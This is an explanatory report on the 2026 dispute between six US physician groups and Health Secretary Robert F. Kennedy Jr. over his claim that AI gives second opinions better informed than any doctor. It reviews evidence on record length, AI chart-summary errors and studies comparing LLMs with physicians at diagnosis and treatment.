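# The dispute between US physician groups and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. over AI and doctors, October 2026

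## What Kennedy said and how the physician groups answered

On September 29, 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told an audience in Washington that artificial intelligence (AI) can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Within two days, the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies issued a joint statement objecting to such claims, which they said "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." Littrell (2026) reported the exchange in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, for the trade magazine Medical Economics. The two sides disagreed about how AI compares with a doctor and whether a doctor can still decide responsibly without it, but neither opposed its use in medicine.

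Kennedy runs the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees drug regulation and the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. He also leads a political movement, Make America Healthy Again (MAHA). In the Associated Press article *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, Perrone (2026) traces his following to Americans who worry about the influence of corporations, including makers of vaccines, drugs, processed foods and pesticides. His relations with organized medicine were bad well before AI became an issue. When MAHA held its first summit, in November 2025, Newsday reported that critics, including some of the country's leading medical associations, said his disregard for established science was feeding public distrust of mainstream medicine.

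### The kind of AI in dispute

The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers first train a program to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. They then train it on graded answers so that it replies to questions instead of just continuing the text. A patient can type in symptoms or upload a lab report and get a reply written for that case, though a false reply can read as smoothly as a true one. Replies draw on patterns from the training text, what the patient supplied, and search results if the developer has connected the model to a search engine.

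Patients can use an LLM through any general chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also offer health chatbots that analyze a user's medical records. According to Perrone, the companies train their models on material that includes thousands of peer-reviewed papers and professional guidelines, and they also use feedback from doctors.

Doctors have also adopted AI quickly. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians that Littrell cites, 81% reported using it professionally, more than double the share in 2023. The advocacy group Defend Public Health, in *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a critical commentary on Kennedy's remarks, says physicians use these tools to search the literature, summarize patient data, write up visits and draft letters. Much of this is paperwork, so the survey does not show that 81% of physicians use AI to diagnose patients.

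### The summit and its sponsors

Kennedy spoke at the second MAHA Summit, an invitation-only event at the Waldorf Astoria hotel organized by MAHA Center Inc., a nonprofit run by the publisher Tony Lyons. The center is one of several private groups through which Kennedy's associates promote his agenda. It states in its program, *Agenda & Speakers* (2026), that it does not coordinate with any government entity on the summit's planning or sponsorship. Many of the speakers were nonetheless government officials. Mehmet Oz, who administers Medicare and Medicaid, had his own session, and the acting head of the Food and Drug Administration sat on a panel about regulation.

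Two of the day's panels explicitly addressed AI. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, was scheduled to speak on the first, shortly after lunch. The second, at 2:55 p.m., was titled "Building the AI Health Stack" and included Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's sales to governments. Kennedy's half-hour conversation with Vice President JD Vance closed the program at 5:00 p.m.

Both AI companies also sponsored the event. Nine days beforehand, *RFK Jr.'s Movement Now Has Corporate Sponsors* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a Politico report that named OpenAI, Anthropic and the retailer Walmart as sponsors and said sponsors would attend a private dinner with the summit's speakers, including HHS officials. Perrone adds that more than a dozen other sponsors had business pending before the federal government. According to Perrone, sponsors paid up to $300,000, and many got speaking slots on panels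 with senior health officials.

Some of the sharpest complaints about this came from inside the movement. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who had served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called the arrangement "classic pay-to-play" and said that the physicians, patients and patient advocates at the core of MAHA were not represented there. Lyons answered that he was trying to build "the biggest movement we can possibly build" to get things done. *The MAHA Metamorphosis* (2026), a KFF Health News podcast episode on health policy, also described a split between mothers who want pesticides and artificial ingredients out of their children's food and entrepreneurs with wellness products to promote. Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, was surprised that a health secretary so suspicious of the food industry did not see "the risk that market incentives may diverge from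 the public good."

Two companies that sell the product Kennedy recommended had helped pay for the event where he recommended it, though this has no bearing on whether his claim is true.

### What Kennedy and OpenAI's representative said

Kennedy began by arguing that doctors lack time. "You may have a medical record that is a thousand pages long," he said, as quoted by Defend Public Health from the summit's video, and the patient gets six minutes with a doctor. "He's not going to be able to review it, but AI can." He then said AI would offer a second opinion better informed than that of any doctor in the country. The thousand-page record is an illustration, and it supports only the claim that a program that has gone through the whole file has information a hurried doctor lacks. Kennedy's conclusion is much broader because it covers every doctor, including one who has read the file.

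Kennedy also made a political argument. He said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them "fact check their own medical advice," and that public officials who say "Trust the experts" would never dominate them again. The two arguments are independent. If the problem is six-minute visits, longer visits or better summaries of the record would help, and doctors would presumably welcome both. But longer visits would not help if the problem is that experts do not deserve trust. The physician groups' reply is easier to understand with both arguments in mind, because only the political one sets the patient's AI against the patient's doctor.

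Kennedy also told Vance that HHS wants Americans to be able to open their full medical record on their phones and have AI synthesize it. Perrone reports that Oz and other officials have also promoted AI as an answer to medical costs, fraud, physician shortages and rural hospital closures, and that Medicare officials have talked with several medical chatbot companies.

Kennedy also recounted what Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told him at a recent meeting about malpractice, which is care that falls below the standard the law expects and injures the patient. In Littrell's account, Altman's view was that a doctor who makes a diagnosis or writes a prescription "without at least checking AI" now commits malpractice. In Defend Public Health's account, Altman said that this *should* be malpractice. The accounts differ on whether Altman was describing current law or saying what the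 law should be, and a listener could easily confuse the two. Both rely on Kennedy's retelling, on stage, of a private conversation.

Millon, by contrast, was speaking for himself when he told attendees earlier in the summit, "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today," as Littrell relays from the Washington Examiner. This makes Kennedy's story about Altman more believable, since someone else at OpenAI said nearly the same thing on the same day. The claims differ slightly, because Altman, as Kennedy told it, was talking about doctors who fail to check, while Millon didn't specify who should get the second opinion, and a patient who goes without one commits no malpractice. Either remark has problems as a statement of law, but the message to physicians was clearly that a doctor who decides without AI is being negligent.

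### The joint statement

Six groups signed the reply.

| Signatory | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Physicians of every specialty |
| American Academy of Family Physicians | Family doctors, who treat patients of all ages |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | Doctors who treat children and adolescents |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | Specialists in pregnancy, childbirth and women's reproductive health |
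| American College of Physicians | Internists, who diagnose and treat adults |
| American College of Surgeons | Surgeons |

The AMA has the widest reach of the six groups and convenes more than 190 state and specialty societies. Family doctors, pediatricians and internists handle most of the primary care that American physicians provide, the kind of short visit Kennedy was describing.

Littrell dates the groups' statement to September 30, the day after Kennedy spoke, but the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated October 1 and says the groups issued it "today." The college may have posted the text a day late.

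The groups named no one, but their timing and targets leave little doubt that they were answering Kennedy. Landi (2026), in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, treated the episode as a physician backlash against him.

The groups objected to claims that, in Littrell's paraphrase, portray AI as inherently better informed than physicians, which is close to Kennedy's own phrase. They also objected to suggestions that physicians can't be trusted to make clinical decisions without first consulting AI, which is what the malpractice remarks amounted to. If the paraphrase keeps the groups' wording, "inherently" means they could grant that an AI is better informed in a particular case and still reject the general claim. They alleged that such talk belittles physicians' expertise and may undermine patients' trust. The claim about trust is a prediction of how patients will behave, and the passages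 Littrell quotes offer no evidence for it.

The groups responded to the picture of the hurried doctor by describing what physicians do. They said physicians evaluate patients "in context, drawing on years of training and experience," ask questions, learn what the particular patient needs, use professional judgment and "take responsibility for the care they provide." The groups did not dispute the thousand pages or the six minutes here, or claim that doctors have read the record. They argued that a doctor's work involves more than having read it, so the two sides were to some extent addressing different points.

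The groups wrote that physicians "have long embraced technologies that improve care" and that AI has "tremendous potential to provide new tools and insights." But they said patient safety, physician expertise and "the humanity of clinical practice" must guide how developers build these tools and how people use them.

The groups also wrote that "pitting physicians against technology or suggesting AI should replace physician expertise" does not advance the work. That criticism fits Kennedy less well, since he had recommended a second opinion, which presupposes a first. Others had gone further in the preceding weeks, notably the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that for cognitive tasks AI alone would probably do better than physicians with or without it. In the same week as the summit, the consulting firm McKinsey asserted,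 as Landi notes, that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. The groups were probably responding to more than Kennedy's speech. They closed by writing, "We need to move carefully, and we need to get this right."

The physician groups had long held this position. The statement's title uses the term "augmented intelligence," which the AMA, in *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence*, says it prefers because it emphasizes AI's assistive role in enhancing human intelligence rather than replacing it. In a 2024 policy paper, the American College of Physicians likewise recommended that AI keep to a supportive role in clinical decisions (Medical Xpress, 2024). Six weeks before the summit, the AMA published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens (2026) reported for Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. But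 whether AI should only ever assist doctors is part of the dispute, and a term that defines it as an assistant does not help settle the question.

### Replies from the health department and outside experts

The department's public reply was to Emanuel, not the six groups, and it was milder than Kennedy's speech. Emily Hilliard, an HHS spokesperson, told Perrone that Kennedy wants to give Americans more control of their health data, using AI to help them understand it, compare it with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors." She said the technology would also let doctors work faster and leave them more time for patients. She made no mention of tyranny and restored the doctor's role in decisions, and the six groups could have agreed with most of what she said.

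Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, had just published a piece in *JAMA* that seemed to align him with Kennedy, but he told Perrone that the secretary "obviously doesn't understand how AI works." He objected to the political argument that patients can use AI to escape the experts. Because an LLM aggregates the medical literature and case studies, he said, "what you're actually getting is medical expertise." Hilliard replied that Emanuel had described only "one narrow use" of the technology. Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expected it to support what medical professionals recommend rather than the contrarian views Kennedy often favors.

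Defend Public Health published its criticism two weeks later, on October 15, accusing Kennedy of telling people not to trust their care providers. That overstates the passage it quotes, which describes the doctor as short of time rather than dishonest, although the line about trusting experts comes closer to supporting the accusation. The group argued more convincingly that information is only one element of care, and that patients also want someone who knows them and can help them navigate the healthcare system.

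The same commentary cites Paul Offit, a professor of pediatrics in Philadelphia, who says that the White House's AI platform, America.gov, gives false and biased information about vaccines. If Offit is right, Emanuel's argument needs a qualification, because whether a model passes on mainstream medical knowledge depends on how its developer trained and instructed it. A developer with other views about vaccines can build a model that does not.

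## What "better informed than any doctor" can mean

A doctor or an AI system can be better informed about a patient's case in several senses, and people on both sides of this dispute shifted between them.

| Subject | What being better informed about it means |
|---|---|
| The record | Having read more of what clinicians have written about this patient |
| Medicine | Knowing more published research and guidelines |
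| The patient today | Knowing more about the patient's present condition, including what an examination shows |
| The right conclusion | Judging better what the known facts mean |

Reaching the right conclusion is, strictly speaking, a matter of judgment rather than information, since two doctors with the same facts can reach different diagnoses. The table includes it because people who call AI better informed often mean that its answers are better.

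Kennedy's example of the thousand-page file is about the patient's medical record. But he compared AI with every doctor in the country, and the only subject on which an AI could plausibly know more than all of them is the medical literature. The six physician groups answered that physicians ask questions and evaluate patients in context, by which they mostly meant learning about the patient's present condition. Kennedy did not say that AI knows more about that.

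Headlines that AI "outperforms" doctors make a claim about judgment, as does the *JAMA* paper Littrell cites, in which Emanuel and Khosla expected AI alone to do best at cognitive tasks. Much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which doctors and AI answer the same written cases. Because both start with the same facts about the patient, these studies can show that AI knows more medicine or reasons better, but not that it knows more about the patient.

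### Kennedy's argument in steps

Kennedy's argument about time runs roughly as follows:

1. A patient's record can be a thousand pages long.
2. A doctor has six minutes with the patient and cannot read the record in that time.
3. AI can read all of it.
4. Therefore AI can give a second opinion better informed than any doctor's.

Kennedy's claim that AI is better informed because it reads more depends on two assumptions. The first is that no doctor makes up the difference by reading outside the visit or by having known the patient for years. The second is that nothing outside the record matters as much as what is in it.

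### How long records and visits are

A thousand-page record is possible but unusual. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the words in earlier notes available to doctors at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. The median patient had 1,735 words of notes in 2006, when the hospital had just adopted electronic records, and 58,662 in 2022, or about 117 pages at 500 words a page. Only 3.74% of recent visits involved more text than *War and Peace*, which would fill about 1,120 such pages. The counts leave out lab and imaging reports and notes from other hospitals, so a full printout would be longer.

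Most patients' records are much shorter than those of people in emergency departments. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined six years of notes on nearly two million adult patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The median record had 4,285 words, or under nine pages. Half of all the text repeated earlier notes word for word, and the share approached 60% in the records with the most notes. A thousand-page record might therefore hold four or five hundred pages of distinct text, which is still far too much to read during a visit.

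Six minutes is also well below the usual length of a primary care visit. *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023) used time stamps from 8.1 million US visits in 2017 and found that the median physician averaged 18.9 minutes with each patient. A quarter of physicians averaged 14.1 minutes or less. Visits of six minutes or less do happen in other kinds of practice. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small study of 68 orthopedic patients, reports median visit times of about 3.6 to 5.6 minutes, depending on the complexity of the case.

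Kennedy's six minutes is a generous estimate of reading time, though. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) observed 23 clinicians who treat military veterans. Their in-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, including 2.8 minutes of chart review. Between patients, they spent another ten minutes in total reviewing charts over a half-day session. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters, in which physicians spent a little over five minutes on each chart.

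At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, the median Wisconsin record would take nearly four hours to read. Kennedy is right that doctors cannot read a long record in full before they decide, though his numbers don't describe the typical patient or visit. The patients with the longest records tend to be old or chronically ill, and a missed detail can do them a lot of harm. A family doctor who has treated someone for ten years is in a better position, having written much of the file.

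### How well AI reads a record

An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the ratio of tokens to words in the Wisconsin notes, a thousand pages is about 840,000 tokens. According to Kahl and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, accepts 400,000 tokens, enough for more than three-quarters of the Wisconsin records, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepts 10 million. Developers can also split a record into parts when it is too long for the model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system called ChatEHR that does this.

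Some tools that doctors use take in much less. Epic, which makes record software for hospitals, offers one that summarizes a patient's notes. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomized trial of it with 284 outpatient physicians. According to the trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, each summary draws on at most 24,000 characters (about eight pages) or 30 notes, so a doctor would be mistaken to assume that it covers the whole file.

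A model that has processed the text must still pick out what matters. Researchers have mostly tested this by having models write summaries and checking them for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and omissions. Omissions are more common than hallucinations.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, summarize 25 hospital stays at an academic medical center. They had trained a separate program on doctors' summaries to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would have covered. For each stay, two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked sentences that the AI summary had missed. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician. One clinician's vote is a lenient standard, but the clinicians reviewed only ten sentences per stay, so there may have been more omissions.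 Lin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by the older GPT-4, in which 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

Physicians who judge summaries in the course of their work report fewer problems. A Stanford tool wrote 1,274 daily summaries of hospital stays over ten weeks, and TechTarget reports that physicians used them in the final discharge documents in 57% of cases. In feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and they rated 88% as having no potential for harm. Using the summaries was optional, according to Stanford University (2026), and the researchers were surprised at how readily the doctors did so. Busy physicians have little time to search the notes for what a summary left out, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the 5.6 omissions per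 summary.

At the University of California, San Diego, ten physicians tried an early version of Epic's tool in 2024 and commented on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information and 5 about false statements. These are counts of comments, not error rates, and the tool ran on the original GPT-4 with a very small context window. But the small window does not explain every omission. One summary left out that the patient was being considered for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the model had summarized.

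Shah and colleagues checked 719 ChatEHR summaries from late 2025 with an automated method that compares each claim with the patient's record but cannot detect omissions. The average summary contained 0.73 claims that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it, though half of the summaries had one such error or none. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, and the purpose of a treatment plan.

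One case involving ChatEHR also supports Kennedy's side. Pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a lymph node biopsy and still could not tell what kind of cancer it was. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution, a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. The pathologists then consulted specialists in skin disease and reached a definite diagnosis. This is one pilot user's account, but it is the situation Kennedy described, in which the answer is in the file and nobody has found it.

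It is unclear how these error rates bear on second opinions, because a model may leave a fact out of a summary and still use it when answering a relevant question. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), several freely available models answered such questions accurately from patients' records, though they made some clinically significant errors. Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so current error rates are probably lower. None of these researchers measured how much a doctor misses when skimming the same record for three minutes, and a summary with five omissions could easily be better than such a skim.

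Doctors can also use AI to read patient records, so its advantage there is over doctors who work without it. In January 2026, an Epic spokesperson said clinicians used the company's patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

### What the record leaves out or gets wrong

An AI that read every page perfectly would still have only what people wrote down, and some of that is wrong. Electronic records let a clinician paste an old note into a new one. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* warns that clinicians can copy symptoms and examination findings that have since changed. Steinkamp and colleagues add that pasted errors can spread through a record until nobody can correct all the copies. A model that finds the same statement in forty notes may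 treat it as well established, even though all but one of those notes copied it.

AI now also causes some of the gaps in the record. Many doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the scribes most often left out patients' personal circumstances, reported symptoms and normal findings. Almost all the general practitioners interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* said that their scribe did not summarize the physical examination correctly, so they typed that part themselves. This is unsurprising, because doctors usually do not describe each step of an examination aloud. If the doctor does not correct the note, an AI that later reads the record will lack any findings the scribe missed.

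Other facts are missing from the record because the patient never told anyone. Someone may have stopped taking a drug months ago, or may drink more than the chart shows. A doctor can ask about these things, which is part of what the six groups meant by evaluating patients in context. A chatbot can ask too, and a patient can type in a new symptom or send a photograph, but a chatbot cannot press on an abdomen or listen to a chest. A doctor has this advantage only if they do the examination, which is less likely in a very short visit.

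### How much medicine AI knows

Kennedy's phrase "any doctor in the country" is most plausible as a claim about knowledge of published medicine. Nobody can read as much of it as developers use to train an LLM, and a specialist in one field will know much less about the others. But a model trained on a guideline may not reproduce it. Kahl and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a widely used model gave plausible but incorrect advice 55% of the time when researchers asked how to resuscitate someone who was not breathing. Models have improved greatly since then. Doctors can also look up what they do not remember, increasingly with an LLM, so knowing less by heart matters less than it used to.

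This kind of knowledge does not help Kennedy's political argument because, as Emanuel said, it comes from the experts. Emanuel also told Perrone that Kennedy "wants AI to mimic what he says," and that good AI will not do that.

### One patient as an example

Suppose a 70-year-old man sees his doctor after three weeks of fever and tiredness. In 2009, another hospital gave him penicillin, and within minutes his throat swelled and his blood pressure dropped. He was too ill at the time to remember it. A letter on page 640 of his 900-page record describes the reaction, but nobody added it to his allergy list, and dozens of later notes contain the pasted line "no known drug allergies." He now has a heart murmur, an abnormal sound heard through a stethoscope. Fever with a new murmur suggests endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, usually at the valves, which doctors often treat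 with penicillin or related antibiotics.

An AI that has read all 900 pages is better informed about the record, as long as it gives the one letter more weight than the dozens of notes that contradict it. The doctor has only a few minutes for the chart and sees only the allergy list. Both know enough medicine to connect fever and a new murmur with endocarditis. The AI probably knows more of the research on alternative antibiotics and on how to test whether an old penicillin allergy has faded.

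Kennedy's claim would hold for the letter but not for the murmur, which only the doctor knows about. The most recent note in the record has "no murmur" pasted from the year before, so the AI may put endocarditis low on its differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

If each uses only their own information, the doctor could make the right diagnosis but prescribe a dangerous drug, and the AI could warn against the drug but miss the diagnosis. If the doctor enters the murmur and the AI reports the letter, both have the facts they need. Which one then reaches the better conclusion depends on judgment, not on the length of the record or the visit.

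## How AI compares with doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions

In the main tests of clinical judgment published in 2026, AI working alone usually named the right diagnosis more often than doctors working alone. It also generally scored higher on treatment plans, though fewer researchers have tested those. Nearly all of this evidence comes from text-based tests, and it doesn't show whether patients end up healthier.

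### How a comparison works

When researchers compare AI with doctors, the result can depend on which cases they choose, what information they give each side, who grades the answers, and what they count as correct.

Many test cases come from teaching material, often the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which experts reason through a puzzling real case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. These cases are hard and have a clear answer, but an editor has already selected the relevant facts. They may also be in a model's training text, so the model might reproduce a memorized answer. Other researchers write new cases, hire actors to play patients, copy text from hospital records, or recruit real patients.

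Some researchers provide all the facts at once, and others reveal them in stages or only on request. Revealing facts only on request is closer to practice, because a doctor who doesn't think to ask about a patient's diet won't learn about it. Doctors usually grade the answers, ideally without knowing which ones came from AI.

The rule for what counts as a correct answer probably causes the most confusion. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and a doctor lists pneumonia, a lung clot and heart failure, in that order. The answer is wrong if only the top diagnosis counts, but right if the true diagnosis can be anywhere on the list. If full marks require exactly the conditions in the answer key, the answer is wrong unless the key has those same three.

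### The Harvard emergency study

The best-known comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 30, 2026), tested OpenAI's o1 model against two experienced doctors. It used the real records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston.

Their preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains the method in more detail. The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period, all of whom the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. They copied text from each patient's record at three stages:

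- At triage, when a nurse decides how soon a doctor must see the patient, the text included age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note.
- After the emergency doctor's evaluation, it included that doctor's account of the illness, examination and reasoning, along with lab and imaging reports.
- On admission, it included the ward or intensive care team's own history, examination and plan.

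The researchers did not clean up the text. o1 and two board-certified internists each read it and gave a differential diagnosis, which the researchers cut to five conditions at most. Two other internists, who had read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish the true diagnosis, then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. A program had put all the lists into the same format to hide their source. When asked to identify the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

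| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was correct for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. On admission, o1 was correct for only two more patients than the better doctor.

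This experiment tests Kennedy's claim more closely than the others because o1 and the two internists all gave second opinions from the record. They had the same text, so o1's lead did not come from reading more of the file. But two internists are a small sample of "any doctor in the country," and they had to judge patients they never met. From the second stage on, o1 also relied on the notes of a doctor who had examined the patient, so its 72.4% partly reflects that doctor's work. The model's lead was largest at triage, when it had no doctor's notes.

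Outside experts praised the methods but disputed how broadly the results apply. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release saying the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions." The task was to list diagnoses, he said, "not real-time decision-making or patient management." Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency doctors often need to decide whether someone requires a bed or immediate treatment, which they can do before they know the exact disease.

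Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper has no analysis of which patients o1 got wrong. The average would not show whether its errors were concentrated among older patients or those who don't speak English. With 76 patients, though, the researchers could hardly have detected such a pattern.

### The Harvard team's written cases

The same researchers also ran five experiments on written cases using o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. On 143 NEJM cases, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. It also did better than doctors on the 101 cases that had a human comparison. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, so memorized answers probably don't explain much of the result.

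The largest gap was in treatment and other next steps. On five cases, scored with a guide that 25 experts helped develop, o1-preview's median score was 89%. In an earlier study, doctors who could consult ordinary references but not AI had a median of 34% on the same cases. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but five cases cover very little of medicine.

o1-preview did not win everything. On six diagnostic cases that nobody had ever published, its median was 97% against 74% for doctors, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor should consider as soon as a patient arrives. That comparison used only 18 cases, but mistakes of this kind can do the most harm.

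OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. Its later models include o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well.

### The Mass General Brigham study

Two weeks before the *Science* paper, researchers at another Harvard-affiliated hospital system published what looks like the opposite result. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and concluded that LLMs "remain limited in early diagnostic reasoning."

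The researchers used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in steps, with questions that ask the reader to select every correct option. The hospital system, Mass General Brigham, reports in its own summary, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the facts. But every model had a failure rate above 80% on questions about the differential diagnosis, according to the same summary.

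That figure depends heavily on the scoring, which gave a model credit only if it chose all the correct options and no incorrect ones. With partial credit, accuracy on the same questions was around 75%, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. The two figures are compatible because a model that judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time will get all six right only about 18% of the time, if its errors are independent.

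OpenAI's o1 was in both studies, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation for the difference between them.

| | Harvard and Beth Israel, emergency experiment | Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Records of 76 emergency patients | 29 published teaching cases |
| Task | List up to five diagnoses | Select every correct option |
| Correct answer | The true diagnosis, or one very close to it, anywhere on the list | All the correct options and no others |
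| Graders | Two internists, who did not know the source | Medical students, one per answer |
| Models | o1 and GPT-4o | 21 models, with optional reasoning settings off |
| Doctors who took the test | Two | None |

No doctors took the Mass General Brigham test, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design it to compare AI with humans. A doctor might also fail most of the differential questions under this rule. The paper nonetheless says that LLMs "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. This difference remains a hypothesis, and the Harvard triage results count against it, because o1 had its largest lead over doctors when the least information was available.

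The settings also limited some models. Many recent LLMs can reason at length before answering, but the researchers left this feature off wherever it was optional. Models built to reason this way scored higher overall than the others, and newer models generally beat older ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released successors to the models tested.

Strict scoring has one advantage over the Harvard rule, which doesn't penalize four wrong diagnoses on a list of five, although each could lead a doctor to order a needless scan or biopsy. Peter Brodeur acknowledged the problem in Harvard's press release, which Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reproduces. A model might get the top diagnosis right, he said, "but also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm."

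### Tests in which AI has to ask for information

In both of those studies, someone else had decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. Microsoft built a benchmark, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, that leaves those decisions to the doctor or the AI. It turns 304 difficult NEJM cases into simulated encounters, each of which begins with a short summary. A second AI model, the "gatekeeper," holds the rest of the case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests.

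Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check the work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), after *Science* published the results in October, that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in about 83% of cases. Doctors who were allowed to look things up were right in about 36%, according to the same article.

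One case shows how the division of labor can help. A patient with bleeding gums, missing teeth and easy bruising had suffered months of falls and leg weakness. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

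The 47-point gap overstates the difference in ordinary practice. The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer patients as puzzling as these to a specialist. Every case was unusual, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one. The tests MAI-DxO chose did have lower estimated costs than those the doctors chose, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

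*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary illnesses, using 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish. Eight doctors (five specialists in family or internal medicine and three trainees) questioned simulated patients, then proposed a diagnosis, further tests and initial treatment. Four general-purpose LLMs did the same, as did Doctorina, a commercial product built on several LLMs. Physician reviewers rated the proposed tests and treatments, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

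| | Right main diagnosis | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The reviewers rated 26.3% of the doctors' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5.3% of those from Claude Opus 5. Doctors did better on a looser diagnostic measure that also accepted plausible alternatives from the answer key, scoring 85.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini but behind the other three models. When doctors missed the main diagnosis, they usually named a plausible alternative.

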